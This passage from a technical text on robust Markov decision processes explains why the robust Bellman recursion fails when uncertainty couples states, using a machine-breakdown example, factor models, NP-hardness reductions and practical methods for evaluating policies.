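The claim about the ends of the segment holds only for (s,a)-rectangular sets. With these sets, the adversary picks the worst row for each action regardless of how often the policy takes it, so a mixture cannot beat the better of its two actions. An s-rectangular set can link the actions, as in Grand-Clément's example with the shared $p$. In that example, a policy that always takes the same action has a robust value of 0, whichever action it takes, because the adversary can prevent the system from ever leaving. Mixing the actions with $x = 0.73$ gives a robust value of 0.85. Wang and colleagues show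 this geometrically as an extra region of robust values outside the one defined by the cones of deterministic choices.

The set of all robust values is a polytope when the uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular and made of polytopes, because finitely many flat pieces then describe it. It can have curved sides when the uncertainty sets are curved, such as L2 balls. It can also have curved sides when they are s-rectangular polytopes, because each mixture of actions has its own cone.

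The set of robust value functions can be non-convex, as it can be when the model is known. Wang and colleagues prove the weaker property that if two policies have the same robust values in every state but one, then for each value in between, some policy attains it in that state. In many of their random examples the set was also star-shaped, meaning that it contained a point from which a straight line to any other point stays inside the set. They also constructed a set that is not star-shaped, though such cases appear to be rare. They leave open how far from convex the set can be.

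## Why the recursion fails when states share uncertainty

For an s-rectangular set, one model is worst from every starting state, and the robust recursion finds it. When the set couples the states, the worst model may depend on the starting state, and the recursion may not find it. The machine whose usage level $\xi$ sets both the breakdown and the repair probability is a small example of this failure.

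### One number, two worst cases

Putting $p = 0.1 + 0.2\xi$ and $q = 0.2 + 0.4\xi$ into the value equations gives

$$v(G) = \frac{2.8 + 3.6\,\xi}{0.37 + 0.54\,\xi}, \qquad v(B) = \frac{1.8 + 3.6\,\xi}{0.37 + 0.54\,\xi}.$$

As $\xi$ goes from 0 to 1, $v(G)$ falls from 7.57 to 7.03, while $v(B)$ rises from 4.86 to 5.93. The worst case is therefore $\xi = 1$ if the machine starts in working order and $\xi = 0$ if it starts broken.

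The two starts disagree because $q$ is always twice $p$. In the long run the machine works two thirds of the time whatever $\xi$ is, and $\xi$ only determines how fast it forgets the state it started in. Forgetting quickly is bad for a machine that starts in G and good for one that starts in B. If the machine starts in G with probability exactly $2/3$, it works two thirds of the time from the first step on, and its return is 6.67 under every allowed model. In other words, every allowed model satisfies

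$$2\,v(G) + v(B) = 20.$$

The pair $(7.03, 4.86)$ gives 18.93, so it is not the value function of any allowed model.

It also doesn't satisfy a one-step equation. With $p = 0.3$, the value from G would have to be $1 + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 7.03 + 0.3 \times 4.86) = 6.74$, not 7.03. The 4.86 is wrong here because an adversary that chose $\xi = 1$ to minimize the value from G must keep $\xi = 1$ after the breakdown, which makes the value from B 5.93. The value from B therefore depends on the $\xi$ chosen for G, and a recursion with one number per state can't record that choice.

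Random starts need their own calculation for the same reason. With an even chance of starting in either state, the return is 6.22 at $\xi = 0$ and 6.48 at $\xi = 1$, so the robust value is 6.22. Averaging the worst cases for the two states, 7.03 and 4.86, gives 5.95, which is too low because it lets the adversary use a different $\xi$ for each start. Such an average is always a lower bound on the robust value, since an adversary with a separate model for each start can do at least as much damage as one with a single model. For a coupled set, the evaluator therefore has to fix the start distribution before computing the robust value.

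### What the recursion computes instead

The robust Bellman operator can also be applied to a coupled set. In each state it uses the $\xi$ that is worst for the next step, which is 1 in state G and 0 in state B. The operator is still a contraction, and iterating it converges to $(5.09, 3.27)$, the same answer as for independent ranges of $p$ and $q$.

The recursion combines the breakdown rate of a heavily used machine with the repair rate of a lightly used one. Such a machine would work only 40% of the time in the long run, compared with 67% under every allowed model. The true worst case lowers the policy's value by 0.15 from the nominal 7.19 given by G, while the recursion gives a loss of 2.10.

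Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for every compact (closed and bounded) set, the recursion returns the robust value of the set's rectangular hull. The one-state problem in $s$ uses only the rows that the set allows in $s$, and the hull allows exactly the same rows there. The operator is therefore the same for a coupled set and its hull.

### An adversary that may change its mind

The value 5.09 is the worst case for a different problem, in which a dynamic adversary resets $\xi$ after seeing whether the machine works and so keeps $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$ forever.

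Grand-Clément separates three such adversaries by what they know when they pick the model for the next transition:

- An adversary that sees the current state and the action just taken attains exactly the worst case over the (s,a)-rectangular hull.
- An adversary that sees the state but not yet the action attains exactly the worst case over the s-rectangular hull.
- An adversary that must choose before it sees the current state, knowing only the past, is still bound by the links between rows.

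The result for the adversary that sees the state holds for any compact set and any stationary policy. An adversary that chooses a model after seeing the state uses only that state's row, so constraints linking it to other rows have no effect. The adversary therefore faces the decision process for the hull, where it gains nothing by changing its choice of row for a state over time.

An adversary that moves before seeing the state faces a harder problem, because it has to act on a belief. Let $b$ be the probability it assigns to the machine working now, and $w(b)$ the lowest return it can force. Then

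$$w(b) = \min_{\xi}\Big[\,b\,\big(1 + 0.9\,w(1-p)\big) + (1-b)\;0.9\,w(q)\Big].$$

The next belief is $1-p$ if the machine turns out to have been working and $q$ if broken. Each plan of the adversary gives a return that is linear in $b$, so $w$, the minimum of these returns, is concave. The expression in brackets is then concave in $\xi$, so only $\xi = 0$ and $\xi = 1$ need checking. In the solution, the machine is used heavily when the probability that it is working exceeds 0.75, and lightly otherwise.

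| Adversary | Start in G | Start in B | Even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one $\xi$ for ever | 7.03 | 4.86 | 6.22 |
| Resets $\xi$ before seeing the state | 6.20 | 4.16 | 5.32 |
| Resets $\xi$ after seeing the state | 5.09 | 3.27 | 4.18 |

The relevant row of the table depends on how the real $\xi$ behaves. The value 5.09 is too pessimistic if $\xi$ is fixed but poorly measured, or if it is drawn at each step independently of earlier draws and of the machine's state. In the second case, because the transition probabilities are linear in $\xi$, the machine behaves exactly as if $\xi$ were constant at its mean, which is one of the allowed models.

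The adversary that sees the state is the right model when someone or something reacts to the state. For example, a manager might run the machine at full load while it works, then give its repair low priority once it breaks. A competitor or an attacker may also respond to what they see. This adversary is also appropriate when the evaluator doubts the link, for instance because the only evidence that crews favour heavily used machines comes from one site. In that case the hull accurately describes what the evaluator knows, and 5.09 is the number to report.

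Slow drift is an intermediate case. If $\xi$ changes over months and the process lasts about ten steps, treating $\xi$ as fixed is a good approximation. If $\xi$ changes within those ten steps and its changes could depend on past states, the middle row is a better approximation.

### One model for every state

The recursion minimises separately in each state and assumes that a single model attains all the minima. For the machine no such model exists, because the minimum is at $\xi = 1$ in state G and at $\xi = 0$ in state B. Dynamic programming, which builds the value of a long process from one-step problems, therefore needs a set in which one allowed model attains the minimum in every state.

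Grand-Clément and colleagues call this the simultaneous solvability property. Suppose each state $s$ has its own table of numbers $V_s(a,s')$, one for each action and next state, and we minimise $\sum_{a,s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\,V_s(a,s')$ over the set separately for each state. The property holds if, for every choice of tables, a single model in the set attains all these minima. They prove that a compact set has this property exactly when the recursion returns the true robust value for all stationary policies, rewards, start distributions and discount factors.

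The argument for rectangular sets also proves sufficiency. Rectangularity is needed there only to show that the model $\hat P$ built from the minimising rows belongs to the set, and simultaneous solvability gives such a $\hat P$ directly.

Necessity follows from the case where the discount factor is 0 and the policy chooses every action with equal probability. The value of a state is then its expected immediate reward. If rewards may depend on the next state, we can set them equal to the tables $V_s$, so the recursion solves the separate problems above. When every state has a positive chance of being the start, the recursion's answer is right only if a single model attains the minimum in all of these problems.

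The next theorem shows that the s-rectangular sets are the only convex compact sets with simultaneous solvability. Take one row for each state, and suppose each row is the only minimiser of some table. Simultaneous solvability requires the set to contain a model that minimises all those tables together, and the only candidate is the model made of exactly these rows. Rows of this kind come arbitrarily close to every extreme point of a state's allowed rows. Because the set is closed, it therefore contains every combination of extreme rows, and because it is convex, it also contains all their mixtures, which make up the whole s-rectangular hull.

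If the set of models is not convex, failing the mixing test does not prove that the recursion fails. For example, a two-state process with one action can be described by $(p, q)$, the probabilities of moving to the first state from each of the two states. Suppose the allowed models are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Taking $p$ from the first model and $q$ from the last gives $(0,\tfrac12)$, which is not in the set, so the set is coupled. The recursion is still always right, because a linear function on a square always has a minimum at a corner, and the set contains all four corners.

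For every convex coupled set, the theorem guarantees that the recursion is wrong for some combination of policy, rewards, discount factor and start distribution, but the recursion may still be right for the problem at hand.

### Factors that push every state the same way

Suppose the repair crew neglects heavily used machines instead of favouring them, so that $p = 0.1 + 0.2\xi$ as before but $q = 0.6 - 0.4\xi$. The set is still coupled, and in the $(p,q)$ plane it is the other diagonal of the same rectangle. Heavy use now means both frequent breakdowns and slow repairs, so $\xi = 1$ is worst from both states. The recursion returns $(5.09, 3.27)$ again, but this time it is the value function of an allowed model, the one with $\xi = 1$.

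Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study a general family of sets that behave like this. All transition rows are mixtures of a few common distributions $w_1, \dots, w_r$ over next states, the factors:

$$P(\cdot \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\,w_i.$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known and non-negative, and they sum to 1. The factors $w_i$ are uncertain, and the adversary chooses each one from its own set, independently of the others. This independence is called r-rectangularity, where $r$ is the number of factors, not the reward.

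The machine with the neglectful crew has three factors. The first always leads to G, the second always leads to B, and the third, $w$, leads to G with probability $1-\xi$. Only $w$ is uncertain. The row of G puts weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 on these factors, in that order, and the row of B puts weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on them. The original machine can't be written with these factors, because its repair probability rises with $\xi$ and would need a weight of $-0.4$ on $w$. A fourth factor that leads to G with probability $\xi$ would remove the negative weight, but the adversary would then have to use the same $\xi$ for it and $w$, so the factors would no longer be independent.

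Without the independence condition, the factor model does not restrict the uncertainty set. Goyal and Grand-Clément show that any uncertainty set can be written with one factor per state-action pair if the factors may depend on one another. If each pair has its own factor and the factors are independent, the model reduces to an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular set.

Suppose rewards depend only on the current state and action. The adversary then minimises expected next-state value against the same vector $v$ in every state. In state $s$ that expectation is

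$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) \sum_i u_i(s,a)\;w_i \cdot v.$$

The weights in this sum are nonnegative, so the adversary does best in every state by making each $w_i \cdot v$ as small as possible. The same choice of factors therefore solves every state's problem, and the recursion is exact. Each round also requires solving only $r$ minimization problems, one per factor, instead of one per state-action pair.

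Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that the recursion always computes the value of the hull, so if it is also exact for the factor set, the factor set and its hull have the same robust value for every policy. They proposed several wider families with this property, including sets in which the weights are uncertain too, as long as each state has its own separate set of weights. In that case, the adversary first picks the worst factors and then the worst weights for each state. They argue that this equivalence undermines the case for such models, which researchers introduced to be less conservative than rectangular ones.

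Goyal and Grand-Clément report that, in two numerical examples, policies computed with a factor set had better worst-case and nominal rewards than policies computed with an s-rectangular set. Since replacing the factor set by its hull would have changed nothing, the gain must come from their s-rectangular set being different from that hull. There is still a good reason to use factors, because they let the evaluator pool data across rows, as with the Mars rover.

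### When the reward depends on the next state

Factor models are no longer exact once rewards depend on both the current and the next state. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and one factor, so that the next state is 0 with the same unknown probability $\lambda$ from either state. The reward is 1 whenever the state stays the same. The adversary would choose a low $\lambda$ in state 0 and a high one in state 1.

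The recursion lets it have both, so the system switches at every step and the robust value comes out as 0. A fixed $\lambda$ can't achieve that. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start in state 0, the return is

$$\lambda + 9\,\big(\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\big) = 18\lambda^2 - 17\lambda + 9,$$

and its lowest value is 4.99. An adversary that resets $\lambda$ before seeing the state does reach 0 here, since it can send the system to state 1 and back again with certainty and always knows where it is.

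The usual way to rewrite the rewards is to enlarge the state to the pair (previous state, current state), so that the reward depends only on the current pair. This doesn't help here because it splits the single factor into two, one leading to pairs that begin with 0 and one leading to pairs that begin with 1. Both depend on the same $\lambda$, so they are not independent.

The condition can be relaxed slightly. If the reward is the sum of a term that depends on the current state and action and a term $f(s')$ that depends only on the next state, the adversary minimises against the same vector, $f + \gamma v$, in every state, so the argument still holds.

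### Screening for colorectal cancer

Grand-Clément and colleagues cite a 2018 medical study in which Joel Goh and colleagues used robust evaluation to compare the worst-case costs of two existing guidelines for colorectal cancer screening. The guidelines are fixed policies, so they only need to be evaluated, without any optimisation. Goh and colleagues used the factor model to describe patients' movements between health states and an algorithm to compute a policy's worst-case value. Goyal and Grand-Clément later built on this work to search for the best policy.

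Factors are a natural choice here. If a type of growth turns malignant faster than doctors thought, the outlook worsens for patients in several health states at once.

Whether the recursion is exact depends on how the analyst assigns costs. A yearly cost of care for each health state satisfies the condition and, by the relaxation above, so does a one-off cost for entering a state. A cost charged only for moving between two particular states depends on both of them and can make the recursion too pessimistic.

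Separate worst cases can also give a misleading comparison of two guidelines. The worst model for one guideline may not be the worst for the other, yet patients under either have the same biology. The machine's two starting states show the same problem. Their worst-case values are 7.03 and 4.86, a gap of 2.17, but under a single model the gap ranges from 1.10 at $\xi = 1$ to 2.70 at $\xi = 0$.

To bound the difference between two policies properly, the evaluator can combine two copies of the process, one under each policy, and reverse the signs of the rewards in one copy. The adversary must use the same transition probabilities in both copies. This constraint links the rows of different states in the combined process, so the comparison is a coupled problem even when the original uncertainty set is rectangular.

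### The hull as a lower bound

Replacing a coupled uncertainty set with its s-rectangular hull is always safe, because a larger set can only lower the robust value and keeps the statistical guarantee. The recursion therefore gives a lower bound on the true robust value from every starting state. Enlarging the set further to its (s,a)-rectangular hull can only lower this bound, and for a deterministic policy the bound does not change.

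An upper bound takes just as little computation, because the value under any single allowed model is one. For the machine starting in G, one run of the recursion gives a lower bound of 5.09 on the robust value, and solving one linear system at $\xi = 1$ gives an upper bound of 7.03.

The recursion's bound is exact if one allowed model contains all the minimising rows, which the evaluator can check. For the original machine, the row of G comes from $\xi = 1$ and the row of B from $\xi = 0$, so the bound may be loose. With the neglectful crew, both rows come from $\xi = 1$, so the bound is the robust value. Only the rows of states that the system can reach from its start have to come from the same model. If several rows tie for the minimum in some state, the evaluator should try each of them before concluding that no model fits.

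The size of the hull is a poor guide to how loose the bound is. The two machines have the same hull, the full rectangle of $p$ and $q$, but the bound is exact for one and 1.94 too low for the other. The difference is whether the shared quantity hurts all the states together or hurts some while helping others. An evaluator who knows the process can often tell which case applies before computing anything.

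### Worst models in the middle of the set

For a rectangular set, the adversary needs only extreme points. The worst values of the machine's shared $\xi$ are also at the extremes, 0 and 1, but this is special to processes with two states and rewards that depend only on the state. Their values are ratios of linear functions of $p$ and $q$ jointly, and the minimum of such a ratio over a segment is at an endpoint. With more states, or with rewards that depend on the next state, a shared parameter can be multiplied by itself along a path, and the worst model may lie anywhere in the set.

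Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example with five states and a single unknown $p$ between 0 and 1. From the start, the system moves with probability $p$ to a gamble and otherwise to a safe state that pays 0.5 per step for ever. Under the policy in question, the gamble leads with probability $p$ to a state that pays 1 per step for ever and otherwise to one that pays −1. With $\gamma = 1/4$ the return is

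$$\tfrac16\left(1 - \tfrac32\,p + p^2\right).$$

The adversary lowers the return by making the system enter the gamble, which takes a high $p$, and then lose it, which takes a low $p$. Its best single choice is $p = 3/4$, which gives a return of 0.073. The return is 0.167 at $p = 0$ and 0.083 at $p = 1$, so an evaluator who checked only the endpoints would report 0.083, which is 14% too high. The hull lets the adversary use $p = 1$ at the start and $p = 0$ in the gamble, which gives a return of −0.083.

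Checking only the endpoints can produce a much larger error. In the example with the reward for staying put, the return is 9 at $\lambda = 0$ and 10 at $\lambda = 1$, but 4.99 at the worst value, $\lambda = 0.47$.

The two shortcuts err in opposite directions. The hull gives a value at or below the true worst case, so any guarantee based on it still holds. Checking only the corners can give a value that is too high, so a policy may earn less than its computed worst case even when the true model is in the set. With a single shared number, the evaluator can avoid both errors by solving the linear system at each point on a fine grid of values. With twenty shared numbers, even ten values for each would require solving $10^{20}$ linear systems.

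## Why evaluation under shared uncertainty is NP-hard

Evaluating a fixed policy over a coupled set is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every problem, though better methods than a grid exist when there are many shared numbers. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be turned into one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

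The usual proof of NP-hardness translates every instance of an older NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the old one too.

### A round trip as the worst case

A Hamiltonian cycle in a directed graph is a route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and ends where it began. Deciding whether a graph has one is a classic NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that reduces this problem to robust policy evaluation.

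The $n$ vertices of the graph are the states, and there is only one action, so the policy has nothing to decide. The system starts at a vertex $s_0$, which pays 1 per visit, and the other vertices pay nothing. The allowed models are all non-negative matrices $P$ that put probability only on edges of the graph and satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,s') = 1 \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad \sum_{s} P(s,s') = 1 \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

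The first condition holds for any transition matrix. The second, on the columns, couples the states: if one vertex sends all its probability to $s'$, no other vertex may send any there. (If no such matrix exists, the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle, and a standard matching algorithm detects that case quickly.)

The return $R$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s_0$. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the system first comes back. After each return the process starts afresh, so $R = 1 + \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\,R$ and

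$$R = \frac{1}{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]}.$$

The adversary therefore benefits from long absences from $s_0$. Because $\gamma^\tau$ is convex in $\tau$, Jensen's inequality gives the lower bound $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] \ge \gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}$.

The other limit is that the mean return time is at most $n$. Let $C$ be the set of vertices that the system can reach from $s_0$. The rows of $C$ keep all their probability inside $C$, which already fills the columns of $C$, so no probability enters from outside. A uniform distribution over $C$ therefore stays uniform after every step. In the long run the system spends a share $1/|C|$ of its time at $s_0$, and the mean return time is the reciprocal of that share, $|C| \le n$. Together the two limits give

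$$R \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the matrix that follows it comes back after exactly $n$ steps every time and reaches this bound.

Conversely, suppose that some allowed $P$ reaches the bound. Then Jensen's inequality holds with equality, and because $\gamma^\tau$ is strictly convex, $\tau = n$ with probability 1. By Birkhoff's theorem, $P$ is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column. Each permutation uses only edges of the graph and splits the vertices into separate cycles. If the cycle through $s_0$ in one of them had only $k < n$ vertices, the system would follow it with positive probability and return to $s_0$ after $k$ steps, contradicting $\tau = n$. So that cycle contains all $n$ vertices.

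The graph thus has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the robust value equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. With four vertices and $\gamma = 0.9$, this threshold is $1/(1-0.9^4) = 2.91$. If the only edges form two separate two-cycles, the system returns to $s_0$ every second step and the value is $1/(1-0.9^2) = 5.26$, so there is no Hamiltonian cycle. If instead every vertex has an edge to every other, and the system moves to one of the other three uniformly at random at each step, the mean return time is again 4. The expected return is 3.08, still above the threshold, because the return time varies and Jensen's inequality is therefore strict.

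The proof uses the column condition in the step on the mean return time. Without it, the system could leave $s_0$ and alternate between two other vertices forever. The return time would then be infinite and the return would be 1, whether or not the graph had a Hamiltonian cycle.

Minimising a linear function over the set of models is the assignment problem, the task of matching workers to jobs at the lowest cost, which has fast algorithms. The difficulty appears only when the adversary minimises a discounted return over the same set.

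### Integer programs and short numbers

Wiesemann and colleagues had proved hardness earlier by a different reduction, from 0/1 integer programming. The problem there is to decide, given integer data $F$, $g$, $c$ and $\zeta$, whether some vector $x$ of zeros and ones satisfies $Fx \le g$ and $c\cdot x \le \zeta$. In the construction, as Kumar and colleagues summarise it, each variable becomes a shared parameter $\xi_j$ between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty set contains one model for every $\xi$ with $F\xi \le g$.

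The adversary can choose fractional values of $\xi_j$, so the construction penalizes them by raising the return. Each variable has its own three states, and the same $\xi_j$ sets successive transitions among them. A large reward $M$ adds an amount to the return that is proportional to $M\xi_j(1-\xi_j)$ and is zero only when $\xi_j$ is 0 or 1. If $M$ is large enough, every $\xi_j$ is very close to 0 or 1 at the lowest return, and the remaining rewards make the return track $c\cdot\xi$. Rounding the $\xi_j$ then gives a true solution, because it changes each constraint by less than 1 and the rounded constraints are inequalities between integers.

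This proof shows that evaluation is strongly NP-hard, meaning hard even when every number in the input is short, and that this is already true for convex polytopes. The result follows because integer programming is hard even when all its integers are small. The proof from Hamiltonian cycles does not rule out that long numbers cause the difficulty, since its threshold $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, written as a fraction with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, has a numerator of 101 digits.

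### Factor models with rewards for particular moves

The recursion is exact for factor models when rewards depend only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 contain a proof, found with ChatGPT, that evaluation becomes NP-hard if rewards also depend on the next state, even with a single factor.

The proof starts from an undirected graph with $n$ vertices. The states are the vertices plus a start state, and from every state the next vertex follows the same unknown distribution $p$. A move between two vertices joined by an edge pays 0. Any other move between vertices pays 1, including staying put. From the first step on, the current and next vertices are independent draws from $p$. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the discount weights on those steps add up to 1, so the return is

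$$1 - \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise.

A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. If the adversary spreads $p$ evenly over a clique of $k$ vertices, the policy earns a reward only when the same vertex is drawn twice in a row, which has probability $1/k$. Motzkin and Straus proved that an even spread over a largest clique minimizes the return. If $p$ gives weight to two vertices with no edge between them, the return is linear in how that weight is divided between the two, so the adversary can move all of it to one of them without raising the return. Repeating this step leaves weight only on a clique, where an even spread is best.

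The robust value is therefore $1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the graph's largest clique. For a triangle with a fourth vertex attached to one corner, it is $1/3$. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-hard, so robust evaluation under shared uncertainty is NP-hard too.

The problem is hard because of the product $p_i p_j$. If rewards depended only on the current vertex, the return would be linear in $p$, and the adversary would put all the weight on the vertex with the lowest reward. Grand-Clément notes that in this case factor models are tractable, as the original papers claimed.

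A variant of the proof needs only one uncertain state if the rewards are uncertain too. From that state, the system moves to vertex $j$ with probability $x_j$, receives reward $-\sum_i A_{ji}x_i$, and earns nothing afterward. The possible reward-transition pairs form an s-rectangular polytope, and the expected reward is $-\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}x_ix_j$, with minimum $-1+1/\omega$. Evaluation can therefore be NP-hard even when uncertainty is independent across states, if rewards and transition probabilities in the same state are coupled.

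### How good an approximation can be

In practice, a value accurate to within some error $\varepsilon$ would be enough, but papers differ on how hard it is to compute. Li and colleagues conclude from the strong hardness result that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the input size and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ unless P = NP. They add that the best realistic hope is a running time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Kumar and colleagues cite the same 2013 proof but call the problem NP-hard "even in approximation". The two claims differ greatly: for an error of one in a million, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 14 and $1/\varepsilon$ is a million.

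The clique proof shows that, unless P = NP, the method Li and colleagues hoped for, with running time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, does not exist for polyhedral sets in general. Such a method could compute the value with error below $1/(2n^2)$ in polynomial time. That would be enough to determine the size of the largest clique, because the possible values $1/k$ and $1/(k+1)$ differ by more than $1/n^2$. The proof uses rewards that depend on the next state, but enlarging the state to a pair of successive vertices, as before, removes that dependence, and the models still form a coupled polytope.

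This does not yet rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a fixed error, say 0.1. The clique problem has a slow one that checks every group of up to ten vertices in time proportional to about $n^{10}$.

A reduction from 3-SAT also covers fixed errors. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", each with three different variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. Let $\xi_j \in [0,1]$ be the probability that a test of variable $j$ comes out true. From the start state, the system moves to a random clause and tests its three variables in turn, with one state per test. As soon as a test satisfies the clause, the system moves to an end state with reward 0. If no test satisfies the clause, the system passes through a state with reward 1 before reaching the end state.

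For the clause above, the probability of earning that reward is $(1-\xi_1)(1-\xi_2)\,\xi_3$. The return is linear in each $\xi_j$ separately, so some choice of zeros and ones minimizes it. The reward comes at step 4, so the robust value is $\gamma^4$ times the smallest fraction of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied.

Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least 12% of the clauses unsatisfied. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robust value is 0 for the first kind and at least 0.079 for the second, so a method that guaranteed an error below 0.039 would distinguish them. The wording of Kumar and colleagues is therefore right for coupled polytopes in general, although the 2013 proof does not establish it.

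### Sets that the proofs do not cover

All of these results concern the worst case over a whole family of problems, and several practically important sets lie outside those families.

If the uncertainty set is a short list of models, the evaluator solves one linear system per model and takes the lowest return. The Hamiltonian proof needs a set in which a few equations describe a huge number of alternatives. With 20 vertices and all edges present, the set has $20!$ corners, about $2.4\times10^{18}$, but only 40 row and column conditions.

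In the proofs, the number of uncertain parameters also grows with the size of the problem. Suppose instead that there is only one parameter $\xi$ and the probabilities are linear in it. By Cramer's rule, the return is then a ratio of two polynomials in $\xi$ of degree at most $n$, the number of states. Unless the return is constant, its derivative is zero at no more than $2n-2$ points, which standard root-finding methods locate in polynomial time. The evaluator only needs to compare the return at these points and at the two ends of the range of $\xi$. For any fixed number of parameters, exact algebraic methods still run in polynomial time, but the exponent of $n$ grows with the number of parameters.

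It is less clear whether evaluation is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a single norm ball around the whole transition table. An L∞ ball limits each entry separately, so it is rectangular and evaluation is easy. For the other norms, Kumar and colleagues argue that the integer-programming proof does not apply, because it needs many linear constraints and a ball supplies only one. For an L1 ball, the construction would encode only integer programs with a single limit on the number of ones, which can be solved by sorting the costs.

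That objection is sound, but it applies to only one proof, and another reduction might still show that evaluation over balls is hard. The algorithm that Kumar and colleagues propose for L2 balls doesn't settle the question either, because it solves one of its steps only approximately.

They also point out that the hard examples need sets with a large diameter, whereas sets estimated from good data are small. However, small sets can still be hard to evaluate exactly. If every vertex of the graph in the clique construction has the same number of neighbours, and $p$ puts weight $1-\delta$ on the uniform distribution and weight $\delta$ on an arbitrary distribution $u$, then the return is a constant minus $\delta^2\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}u_iu_j$. Minimising it over $u$ still means finding the largest clique, which is NP-hard for these graphs too.

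But with $\delta = 0.1$, the returns of the best and worst models differ by less than 0.01. In general, the return over a small convex set is almost linear in the errors, and minimising a linear function over such a set is easy. Only a correction proportional to the square of the set's size remains hard to compute.

### Choosing a policy and choosing a model

As noted at the outset, choosing a policy is easier than choosing a model because the set of policies is a product over states and a coupled set of models is not. The occupancy measure explains why the product matters so much. For a model $P$, let $x(s,s') = d(s)\,P(s,s')$ be the expected discounted number of moves from $s$ to $s'$. In terms of $d$ and $x$, the return and the flow equation are both linear:

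$$\sum_s d(s)\,r(s), \qquad d(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma\sum_s x(s,s').$$

A linear constraint on a single row also stays linear. Multiplying $D_s P_s \le b_s$ by $d(s)$ gives $D_s x_s \le b_s\,d(s)$, where $x_s = d(s)\,P_s$. The adversary's problem over an s-rectangular polytope is therefore a single linear program. The decision-maker's problem has the same form, with $x(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ and the constraint $\sum_a x(s,a) = d(s)$ in each state.

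A constraint that links rows does not survive the change of variables. The column condition of the Hamiltonian proof becomes

$$\sum_s \frac{x(s,s')}{d(s)} = 1,$$

with a different unknown in each denominator. No single multiplication clears them all, because the system visits different states different numbers of times.

The roles can also be reversed, so that a decision-maker picks an outgoing edge at each vertex and wants as few visits to $s_0$ as possible. This is an ordinary decision process with a known model. On the four-vertex graph with all edges, the best policy leaves $s_0$, never returns and collects 1. If the probabilities of choosing the edges into each vertex must add up to 1, the best policy is a Hamiltonian cycle whenever the graph has one, so choosing a policy becomes NP-hard.

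Such links between a policy's choices arise when a decision-maker can't tell certain states apart and must act the same way in all of them. Grand-Clément cites results showing that finding the best stationary policy in these partially observable processes is hard even when the transition model is known exactly.

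## Evaluating a policy under shared uncertainty

Because the problem is NP-hard, no single fast method can handle every coupled set, but many coupled sets in practice have enough structure for an exact or nearly exact answer. An evaluator should try the methods below in order, since the earlier ones take less computation and give stronger guarantees. As before, the return of any allowed model is an upper bound on the robust value, and the robust value over the rectangular hull is a lower bound.

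### A list of models

For a finite list of models, solving one linear system per model gives the exact answer. When the models differ from the nominal one in only a few rows of the transition matrix, the Sherman–Morrison formula replaces most of these solves with updates that require less computation.

Lists of transition models often come from random draws, for example from a Bayesian posterior over transition probabilities. The lowest return among the draws then estimates a low percentile of the return, not its worst case. After 99 draws, a new draw from the same distribution has on average a 1% chance of giving a lower return than all of them.

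A list also leaves out mixtures of its models, and a mixture can be worse than every model on the list. In the earlier five-state example with the gamble, $p=3/4$ was such a mixture.

### One or two shared numbers

For a single shared parameter $\xi$, a grid is the obvious method, and a bound on the slope of the return shows how fine it must be. If only the transition probabilities depend on $\xi$, the slope is

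$$\frac{dJ}{d\xi} = \gamma \sum_s d(s)\;\frac{dP_s}{d\xi}\cdot v,$$

where $J$ is the return, and $d$ and $v$ are the occupancy measure and value function at $\xi$. For the machine starting in G, the slope at $\xi=0.5$ is $-0.44$, so heavier use lowers the return.

We can bound the slope of the return without solving for anything. The machine's values differ by at most 10, $dP_s/d\xi$ moves at most 0.4 of probability, and the discounted visits add up to 10, so the slope is never steeper than $0.9\times10\times0.4\times10 = 36$. The lowest return on a grid with spacing $h$ is therefore at most $18h$ above the true minimum, and 1,800 intervals guarantee an error of at most 0.01. The bound is very cautious, since the true slope never exceeds 1.32, but solving a two-state system about 1,800 times takes almost no time.

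Finding the exact minimum often takes less computation than evaluating the return on a fine grid. If the probabilities are linear in $\xi$, the previous section's argument bounds the number of candidate minima by the number of states. The number of rows that $\xi$ affects gives a better bound. Write $P_\pi = A + \xi B$, where the rank $k$ of $B$ is at most the number of affected rows. The return is then a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most $k$, with at most $2k-2$ interior candidates. In a process with 1,000 states where $\xi$ affects three rows, there are at most four interior candidates plus the two ends of the range. Solving the system at seven values of $\xi$ is enough to determine the ratio.

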